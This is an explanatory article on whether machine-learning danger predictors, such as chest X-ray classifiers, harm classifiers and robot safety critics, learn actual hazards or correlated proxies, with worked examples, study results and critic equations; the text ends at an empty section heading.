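# Do Models Trained to Predict Danger Learn the Hazard or Its Proxies?

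## What does it mean to learn a hazard rather than a proxy?

A danger predictor is a machine-learning model that scores how dangerous a situation is from a description of it. Medical imaging, robotics and text moderation all use such models, and their scores affect which scan a radiologist reads first, whether a robot halts, and whether a chatbot refuses a request. Developers train these models on examples without specifying what makes a situation dangerous. A model that predicts well may therefore have learned the hazard itself or a proxy, something that usually accompanied the hazard in the examples.

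### Danger predictors and their parts

A diagnostic image classifier scores a scan, such as a chest X-ray, for a disease. A safety critic is part of a robot's control system and estimates the chance of a later failure, given the robot's current state and an action it might take. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic whose only label is a 0 or a 1 for whether a state counts as a failure, such as the robot having fallen or dropped an object. Training carries that label back in time to the states and actions that led up to it. A cost predictor is similar but estimates a penalty for being unsafe. Harm classifiers work on text. A toxicity filter scores comments for abuse, and a guard model labels the prompts and responses of another model as harmful or harmless.

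These models all learn from labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as a radiologist's finding or a crowd worker's judgement that a comment is abusive. Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. But the labels don't include the reasons behind them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using labelled pictures, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

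Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the representation, and the last step, which turns them into a score or verdict, is the readout. To find out what a representation contains, researchers often freeze the network and train a very simple classifier to predict some property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced one such classifier, the linear probe. For a list of activations h, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. Some developers also use probes as monitors, and a probe that flags harmful requests is itself a danger predictor.

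The usual measure of a predictor's scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Hazards, proxies and shortcuts

The hazard is the feature of a situation that causes the harm or makes it likely. A proxy is a feature that goes with the hazard in the data but can change while the hazard stays the same. Take a camera system that is supposed to warn of slippery floors. The hazard is water on the tiles, and the arrows below run from cause to effect:

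```
umbrellas <--- rain ---> WATER ---> someone slips (harm)
                           |
                           +---> shine in the photograph
                           |
                           +---> staff respond ---> warning sign
```

The umbrellas and the sign are both proxies, because removing either would leave the floor just as slippery. They appear in the photographs for different reasons. Umbrellas and water have a common cause, rain, which statisticians call a confounder. People put up the sign in response to the hazard, just as doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung. Some proxies are effects of the hazard itself rather than of people's response to it, such as muddy footprints leading away from a puddle.

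A correlation can also come from how someone assembled the dataset, a route that has no arrow in the diagram. If every wet photograph came from a building whose camera prints the date in the corner, the presence of a date would predict water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes such sampling-induced correlations, like a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures, from world-induced ones, like the tendency of waterbirds to be near water. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a less obvious case, in which a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many, but horror films do so only when they are excellent, genre predicts rating in the dataset even if it does not among all films.

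A decision rule that relies on a proxy, and works only where the proxy and the hazard still go together, is a shortcut. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had described under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces). In the paper's toy experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes no longer followed that layout, because it had learned to classify them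 by position.

At least three rules fitted that training set: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the same layout could not have shown which rule a model had learned. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

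### When a non-causal cue is good evidence

By the definition above, smoke is a proxy for fire, because a smoke machine produces smoke without fire and some flames give off hardly any. People still accept smoke detectors despite this. Smoke is a common example of a sign that carries information about its cause, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses it that way.

Danger predictors can hardly do without such signs. A camera can't detect water on a floor directly. It records shine, which fresh wax can also produce. Shine is still tied more firmly to the hazard than the warning sign is, because water reflects light in much the same way in every building, while the sign's placement depends on the habits of the cleaning staff. A cue can also be dependable when it and the outcome only share a cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations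 in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. A model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well, even though lighting the beach with floodlights would not move the sea.

A correlation may be called "spurious" because it is non-causal or because it is unreliable, which are different problems, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was failure to generalise (126 papers). Other reasons were irrelevance to the task (104), social or ethical harm (80), and a mismatch with what a human would have used (53), with some papers counted more than once. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what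 the developer or user wanted.

That seems too strong for danger prediction, because the harm itself largely determines what counts as the hazard. A wet floor is slippery whatever anyone intended. The choice of task still matters, though. If the task is to find floors that staff have marked, the sign is the right thing to detect. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) offer a workable criterion for image classifiers. They accept that humans also use context, and call a contextual cue harmful if it is enough to trigger the classification when the object is absent.

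### Words that matter but do not suffice

Hazards and proxies are harder to separate in text, since many suspect words contribute to the meaning. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classify these features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced with something else in an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label appears when the feature is added to an example that has neither. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency.

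The name of a director in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing Spielberg with another director leaves the review just as favourable, because the name is associated with the label but has no causal connection to it. The word "not" is also insufficient to determine what a sentence implies, but it is often necessary, and a reader who skipped it could misread the sentence. A good model should ignore the director's name and attend to the "not".

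Like "not", the word "kill" can change whether a sentence is harmful, but a harm classifier can't rely on it alone. Replacing "kill" with "thank" makes a question about how to kill a neighbour harmless, but a question about how to kill a frozen computer program was harmless already. A filter that flags every sentence containing "kill" has learned a shortcut, but one that ignores the word would also be poor. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing this kind of feature in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They erased from a language model's activations the information about how many words the two sentences share, which is necessary but insufficient for the task. Accuracy on the hardest-hit group of examples fell sharply. Erasing information about an irrelevant punctuation mark, which they had added to the data, made little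 difference.

The two kinds of feature also need different tests. For the director, the tester can simply swap the name and see whether the score changes. For "kill", the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it, and the new text may be difficult for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues found this problem when they tested RoBERTa-large, a language model, on pairs of sentences that shared nearly all their words although the second did not follow from the first. The model was right 56.2% of the time on one test set and 93.6% on another. The set with the lower score required grammatical knowledge, such as how the passive works, that was rarely needed for the training data. A low score on this kind of test can mean that the model relies on the shared words or that it is unfamiliar with the rest of the sentence.

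### The criterion

A predictor has learned the hazard to the extent that its score changes when the hazard alone changes, and stays put when the proxy alone changes. Veitch and colleagues give the second half a formal shape. Let Z be the proxy, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else left alone. Write f for the function that turns an input into a score. It has the property they call counterfactual invariance when

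f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A system that calls every floor dry is perfectly invariant to warning signs, but it hasn't learned to detect wet floors. The criterion therefore also requires predictions to change when the hazard does. Geirhos and colleagues call a network's insensitivity to features that should matter "excessive invariance."

The direct way to apply the criterion is with counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ only in the hazard or only in the proxy. For floors, these are easy to make by photographing the puddle with and without the sign. Existing data, such as last year's X-rays, can't be recreated this way, but Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that an analyst can check without pairs if the dataset records the proxy. When the labelled hazard causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow on a scan, an invariant score must be statistically independent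 of the proxy among cases with the same label. A predictor that fails this check is not invariant, but one that passes may not be either, because the check concerns averages over many cases and invariance is defined for each case.

### Ten thousand floors

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 photographs of floors, 1,000 of them wet. Staff have put warning signs on 80% of the wet floors and forgotten to remove them from 2% of the dry ones. Consider a system that detects only the signs.

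| Group | Floors | Verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, with sign | 800 | wet | 100% |
| Wet, no sign | 200 | dry | 0% |
| Dry, with sign | 180 | wet | 0% |
| Dry, no sign | 8,820 | dry | 100% |

The system classifies 9,620 floors correctly, an accuracy of 96.2%, and its AUROC is 0.89. Testing it on more photographs from the same buildings would give about the same figures. But it misses every wet floor without a sign, where a warning would do the most good because nobody there has given one.

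Worst-group accuracy shows this. The analyst divides the data by every combination of label and proxy, computes the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. The sign detector scores zero. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the measure to Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored zero in that group, so this one was evidently using the bird as well. The measure can be used only if somebody already suspects the proxy and has labelled it.

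The average can also fall sharply without any change in the system. If the sign detector is moved to a building where staff mark only 10% of wet floors, and everything else stays the same, it misses 900 wet floors and raises 180 false alarms. Its accuracy drops to 89.2%, slightly worse than calling every floor dry, and its AUROC drops to 0.54. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes a harsher version of this change, in which an attribute correlated with the disease in the training data is correlated with its absence in the test data.

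### Encoded, used, and robust to the proxy

None of these figures describes what happens inside the network, and there the word "learned" can mean several things. Suppose the representation of a floor contains two numbers. One, g, is 1 when the tiles shine with water and 0 otherwise. The other, s, is 1 when a sign is in view. (Assume that no floor has fresh wax, so that g is always right.)

If the readout gives a warning whenever s = 1, the system is the sign detector from the table. A linear probe on the same activations would still detect the water with perfect accuracy, because they also encode g. The system therefore encodes the hazard without using it to decide when to warn. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring that a model uses information because it encodes it. A representation may hold information that no later step uses, such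 as information left over from earlier processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also treats the presence of information and the ability of later layers to use it as separate conditions. It also raises the possibility that a probe detects a correlate of the property it was meant to find.

If the readout instead warns only when g + s exceeds 1.5, meaning that both water and a sign are present, the system does use the hazard. Drying the floor while leaving the sign up stops the warning. The false alarms are gone and accuracy rises to 98.0%. But removing the sign from a wet floor also stops the warning, so the output still depends on the proxy, and the system still misses the 200 unmarked wet floors. Only a readout that depends on g alone meets the whole criterion.

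The probe would get the same perfect result on all three systems because their representations are identical. To find out whether the readout uses g, a researcher has to intervene on the activations, for example by setting g to zero and checking whether the score changes. The researcher also has to remove the sign to find out whether the verdict would stay the same without it.

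## What did medical-image classifiers rely on?

Nobody can retake an old X-ray with only the proxy changed, so most early studies of medical images inferred what a classifier relied on from the pattern of its mistakes. Some patterns support that inference much better than others. The networks in the cases from 2018 to 2024 are old, but later papers still cite these cases as the standard examples of shortcuts in medicine.

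### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks for reading X-rays still worked at a hospital outside their training data. They knew of no earlier study that had done this. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's patient-care network. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which analyse an image by passing small filters over it. They held out the Indiana images for testing and trained no pneumonia classifier on them.

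The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 only when the test set mixed their images. When it was tested on the two hospitals separately, its AUROC was 0.733 and 0.805, about the same as for the classifiers trained on one hospital. Its fall to 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't seem to reflect a large loss of ability. Across the two hospitals' data, about 91% of the images labelled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever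 the lungs look like, gets an AUROC of 0.861.

So the drop mostly reflects an inflated starting figure. In Indiana, the joint classifier even did slightly better than the two single-hospital ones, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885).

A network can exploit the difference between the hospitals only if it can tell them apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 99.95% of test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify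 the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

Using images from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

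These results show that the proxy was available, but not that the pneumonia classifiers used it, because the networks that identified hospitals and departments were trained specifically for that task. The evidence of reliance comes from another experiment, in which the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted the label. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

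| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the classifier did equally well on the training hospitals and on Indiana. The more unevenly pneumonia cases were divided between the training hospitals, the better it did on those hospitals and the worse it did on Indiana. Differences in scanners or labelling habits can't explain this, since they were the same in all five sets. The evidence is stronger for the rise in the internal scores than for the fall at Indiana, because the Indiana figures again rest on 39 cases and their confidence intervals overlap.

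### What else lowers a score at an outside hospital?

Few studies include an experiment like that one. More often, studies show only that a classifier does worse on data from elsewhere, which could have causes other than a shortcut.

If a disease becomes less common at a hospital, the AUROC doesn't change for that reason alone, but the share of alarms that are correct can fall sharply. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the joint classifier caught 95% of pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai and about the same share in Indiana. Its alarms were correct 49% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.3% of the time in Indiana, although the AUROCs were nearly identical (0.805 and 0.815). Pneumonia was rarer in Indiana, which is enough to explain the difference without a shortcut.

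The same label may also mean different things at different hospitals. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from the written reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH or Indiana applied. Radiologists also differ in when they think a possibility is worth mentioning. The NIH labels also came from reports rather than from a check of each image, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, and they include positive labels on images taken after treatment. That paper repeats its main result on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung pixel by pixel. Older studies could not always take this precaution.

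A classifier that looks for the right signs of disease can still miss them if the disease is mild or the image is poor. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, and milder disease leaves fainter signs. Image quality also varies, often in ways that nobody records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes how subtle differences in image acquisition between hospitals degrade a classifier's performance without triggering the usual checks for unfamiliar inputs.

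Testing at outside hospitals can also make a classifier look more useful than it is. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier could do well at every new hospital and still be of little clinical use if it relies on a feature of ordinary medical practice that exists everywhere, such as the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. A tube called a chest drain lets the air out. The drain is much easier to see on an X-ray than a thin layer of air, and it usually means that somebody has already diagnosed the condition.

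Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce a well-known classifier. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 was close to earlier reported results and did not reveal this gap, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

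Patients without drains are the ones who need a detector, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Like a wet floor without a sign, an untreated collapsed lung is a hazard without its proxy. Patients arrive in an emergency department before anyone has put in a drain, so a classifier that relies on drains might clear the people it is meant to find.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is strong evidence of a clinical failure, but weaker evidence of its cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the network to do better on drained lungs partly because the drains were conspicuous, but also because drained cases were more common in the data and had more accurate labels. Their other datasets show that such gaps can appear without an apparent proxy. A network for hip fractures caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. On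 X-rays of limbs and joints, the AUROC was 0.91 for abnormalities in general and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which is hard to see and which the labels recorded in only 60% of cases.

Collapsed lungs without drains might simply be harder to detect. The labels on post-treatment images are another complication, because if the lung had already re-expanded when the X-ray was taken, only the drain would still match the label.

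In the same paper, the researchers used a simple algorithm to cluster the images of collapsed lungs by the network's activations just before the output. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. The activations therefore encoded the drain, or something that goes with it, whether or not the output used that information.

A later study, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), comes closer to testing whether classifiers use chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. Earlier work had found that classifiers detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other, and the proportion of patients with drains also differs between men and women. The study compared performance on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, before and after balancing the data so that drains no longer favoured either sex. The performance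 gap between the sexes was significant before balancing (p < 0.001) but not afterwards (p > 0.1). This change is hard to explain if the classifiers ignored the drains, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

Not every model shows such a large gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached probes to successive layers of a model trained on both images and medical text. They found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, their labels for drains in healthy lungs came from another network, and in three of the five healthy-lung images they inspected, the label had missed a drain.

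### Markers, ink and refried beans

A proxy can also be at the edge of the image. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and, in the words of their paper's title, found "shortcuts over signal". *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as an example of networks using text and side markers. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* summarises it more cautiously, as showing that the models could exploit confounding factors rather than the disease.

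If sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals whose images carry different markers, a network could use the marker as a shortcut. Only a test that alters the marker itself would show that the network does so.

Surgical ink allows a more direct comparison. Surgeons may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before cutting it out, so ink in a photograph, like a drain, can be a response to the hazard. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues examined how such markings affected a network for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts their finding that the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them, and that its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly clears, fell significantly.

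Those moles were harmless with or without ink, so the network failed the second half of the criterion: its score changed with the proxy even though the hazard was absent. Such a comparison is most convincing when it uses the same mole with and without ink, since surgeons may be more inclined to mark moles that look worse. It also does not test the first half of the criterion, because a network that overreacts to ink may still recognise melanoma well on unmarked skin.

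Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) picked targets that an X-ray couldn't plausibly reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the NIH-provided Osteoarthritis Initiative collection. The networks learned to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

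Beans leave no known trace in a knee, so the network must have used a proxy, something else that varied with diet. The researchers could infer this from the choice of target without editing any images, but the inference doesn't identify the proxy. One of the authors told Healthcare in Europe that the problem went beyond clues to race or gender, and that the algorithm could even learn the year of an X-ray. Eating habits presumably differ between the places and groups the patients came from, and the images carry traces of both.

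If a network can predict bean-eating from a knee image, then predicting a disease from one with similar accuracy is poor evidence that the disease is visible in the knee. A classifier for arthritis may not use the same traces, though, because arthritis changes the joint. That gives the classifier a real signal to learn from, which the bean classifier lacked.

### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

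Image generators have since made it possible to change one thing in an X-ray and leave the rest roughly as it was. In *RoentMod* (2026, first released as a preprint in 2025), Cooke, Jung and colleagues present a tool of the same name that takes a real chest X-ray and a short instruction, such as "left upper lobe mass", and produces a version of the same chest with that finding added. They use it to test whether classifiers rely on other diseases as proxies. Hospital patients often have several conditions at once, so a network that learns many diagnoses together may learn that any sign of illness makes all of them more likely.

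RoentMod builds on RoentGen, an existing diffusion model trained to generate chest X-rays from text. A diffusion model of this kind starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text description. Cooke and colleagues combined RoentGen with a publicly available method that starts from a real image, adds a limited amount of noise, and then has the model remove the noise, guided by the text. One setting controls how far the result may depart from the original image, and another controls how closely it must follow the text. The combination needed no further training.

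To check that the edits worked, two readers with radiology training judged 800 edited images without knowing the instructions given to RoentMod. About 93% looked realistic. Six findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to contain them: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), pneumonia, a hernia and a lung mass. The researchers dropped two others, emphysema and small nodules, which RoentMod added less reliably.

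For the test, they took real X-rays with no recorded findings and made six edited versions of each, one per disease. They ran four publicly available models on each original and its edited versions. Because one model's 0.6 may mean the same as another's 0.9, they converted every score into its percentile among that model's scores for the whole dataset. They reported the median change in percentile between the original and the edited image.

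Adding one disease changed the scores for all the others in every model, although a mass in the upper lung, for example, should give a doctor very little information about whether the patient has a hernia. The effect was large in ElixrB, a chest X-ray model from Google, whose scores for pneumonia and oedema shifted by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

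This is better evidence of reliance than a subgroup gap because both images show the same chest. But the images are not perfect counterfactual pairs. RoentMod added an enlarged heart without instruction in 35% to 50% of the edits for most other diseases, and in 92% of those for oedema, so a higher score for heart enlargement was often correct. Readers also disagreed with one another about oedema and about real cases of pneumonia, so it is harder to say that a higher score for either was a mistake. Cooke and colleagues add that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

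Their experiments also only add findings, so they can show whether a score rises when the right or wrong disease appears. Testing whether the score falls when a real disease disappears and everything else stays the same would require edits that remove findings, such as erasing the air around a lung but leaving the drain in place.

The researchers then trained their own network on real NIH images and edited ones, and compared it with an existing model trained only on real NIH images. PadChest, the second test set below, comes from a Spanish hospital that supplied no training images for either model.

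| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

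The AUROC rose for all six findings at NIH and for five of the six in Spain, where most of the gains were small. When the researchers repeated the editing test on the new network, most of the unwanted responses had disappeared. The network still scored pneumonia too high after they added a mass, and an enlarged heart too high after they added oedema. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the edits, because the older model was trained on a different selection of the NIH images. Larger models trained on images from many hospitals also did better outside NIH. On PadChest, Ark+ scored 0.877 for pneumonia, compared with 0.675 for the retrained network.

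Retraining also created a new shortcut. Each edited image had exactly one disease deliberately added, so in the training data one finding became a sign that the others were absent. The network learned this correlation and gave scores that were too low when a patient had two conditions. Cooke and colleagues call this a slight "reverse" shortcut and suggest adding several diseases to the same image. Edited data have their own correlations, which come from how the edits are designed.

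Pneumonia remained difficult to detect even after retraining. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the retrained network's AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. A shortcut seems unlikely to explain most of that, since Ark+ had been trained on images from the same hospital and still scored only 0.610. The labels are a more likely cause. In the counts from Cooke and colleagues' preprint, 19.8% of the Boston images carry a pneumonia label, compared with 0.9% of the NIH images. With a gap that large, the label probably doesn't mean the same thing in both datasets, although Boston's patients may also have been sicker.

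### Locating a shortcut in the pixels

Adding or removing something requires knowing what to edit. A patient's sex is a proxy for disease in some datasets, and networks can predict it from a chest X-ray, but the image contains no single object that an editor could remove. To find out which parts of an image a network relies on, researchers usually use a heat map, which colours each part by how strongly it appears to affect the output.

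Heat maps have helped to find visible shortcuts such as side markers, but a map shows only where the network found something, not what it found. A bright patch over the side of the chest could mean the drain or the air around the lung, because the two are often close together. If the proxy is invisible to people, a radiologist can't identify it from the map. Some maps may contain little information about the network. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the maps were tracing edges in the picture. The maps from the refried-beans network were also spurious, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*.

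OSCAR, a method that Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to extract more information from heat maps by comparing those of three networks across a whole test set. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect pleural effusion, and the proxy was the patient's sex. Müller and Berens use the same pairing in their benchmark of training remedies. The audited network trained on 10,000 images, in which all but 25 of the images with effusion were of women and all but 25 of those without it were of men. A second network learned the same task from data with equal numbers of images for each combination of sex and effusion. A third learned to predict sex.

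The method divides every heat map into regions, averages the heat in each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all the test images gives one profile per network. Call the profiles A for the audited network, B for the balanced one and S for the sex predictor. A plain correlation between A and S wouldn't say much, since any network that reads chest X-rays is likely to attend to the chest. OSCAR therefore removes from A and S whatever a straight-line fit on B can predict, and correlates the remainders:

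ρ = corr(A − Â(B), S − Ŝ(B)),

where Â(B) and Ŝ(B) are the predictions from B. A high value means that where the audited network departs from the balanced one, it departs in the direction of the sex predictor. Each region's contribution to the correlation then gives a map of where the shortcut seems to lie.

On the chest X-rays, ρ was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. As the researchers added more men with effusion and women without it to the training data, ρ fell towards zero and accuracy rose in the group where it was lowest. The map showed contributions spread over the whole image, with no single hot spot. This would fit a cue such as the shadow of breast tissue, though Achara and colleagues note that the networks may not follow this human explanation. In a companion test on photographs of faces, where gender was a proxy for hair colour,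 the map highlighted the lower part of the face.

The study also compared this measure with a simpler test of whether the network encodes sex. A linear probe recovered sex from the audited network's activations with an AUROC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced network of the same type with an AUROC of 0.909, even though the balanced network was far more accurate in its worst-off group. The probe barely distinguished a network with a strong shortcut from one with little or none. Earlier work using a method called shortcut testing had already shown that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always make their predictions unfair.

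Achara and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and it depends on the balanced network being a fair reference, which they don't claim it is in every respect. They also tried one intervention, in which they turned down activations from regions their maps associated with the proxy and turned up those from regions associated with the task while the audited network was running. On the face photographs, this raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 20.8% to 74.8% for one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% for the other. Shuffled versions of the maps gave no comparable benefit for the first network. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell slightly for the other. Effusions don't always appear in the same place, and a cue spread across the whole chest is difficult to turn down without also losing the signs of disease.

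## What do robot safety critics and cost predictors learn?

It is less obvious what counts as the hazard for a moving robot than for a chest X-ray, which shows a condition the patient already has. A robot's safety critic scores a failure that hasn't happened yet, and whether it happens depends partly on what the robot does next. What counts as the hazard also depends partly on how the critic is trained.

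### How a safety critic learns

Let I(s) be the 0-or-1 failure label of a state s. For a robot that takes action a in that state, the critic that Srinivasan and colleagues describe estimates

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the robot takes there, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the robot has already failed, the value is 1 and the calculation stops. Otherwise, the value is γ times the value expected one step later. With γ = 0.9, a failure certain to come in ten steps scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A 39% chance of failing at the next step scores about the same, so the value combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come.

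The critic is trained on recorded steps from the robot's runs. For each step, an older copy of the network supplies the value on the right-hand side of the equation, and training moves the current network's estimate closer to the result. Repeating this carries the failure label back to earlier states. The robot then uses the finished critic to discard any action whose score is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic in settings that could tolerate failures, then used it to restrict the robot's actions while the robot learned new tasks.

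A cost predictor uses a similar equation. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, write it as

Q_c(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · E[Q_c(s′, a′)],

where C is the cost of the current step, from 0 to 1. Nothing in this equation stops the sum after the first failure, so costs accumulate. A robot that scrapes a wall at every step, at a cost of 1 each time, gets a value of 10 with γ = 0.9, whereas the failure critic's value can't exceed 1. The cost version suits tasks that allow a limited amount of violation (Zhang and Guo illustrate it with a limit of 25). The failure version suits harms that should not happen even once.

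Both equations contain the next action, a′, which comes from the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The same state and action can therefore get different scores depending on which policy chooses the later actions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that even a cautious action may look unsafe if the recordings come from early in training, when the robot acted almost at random and often failed soon afterwards. To reduce this overestimate of risk, they train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions. Its scores then describe the risk for a robot that continues to have its risky actions blocked.

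A critic can also make the opposite error. If an operator grabs the robot whenever it approaches a staircase, the recordings will contain few falls there. A critic trained on these recordings might score the top of the stairs as safe, just as outcomes recorded after treatment can make a disease look mild.

### Failure or the point of no return?

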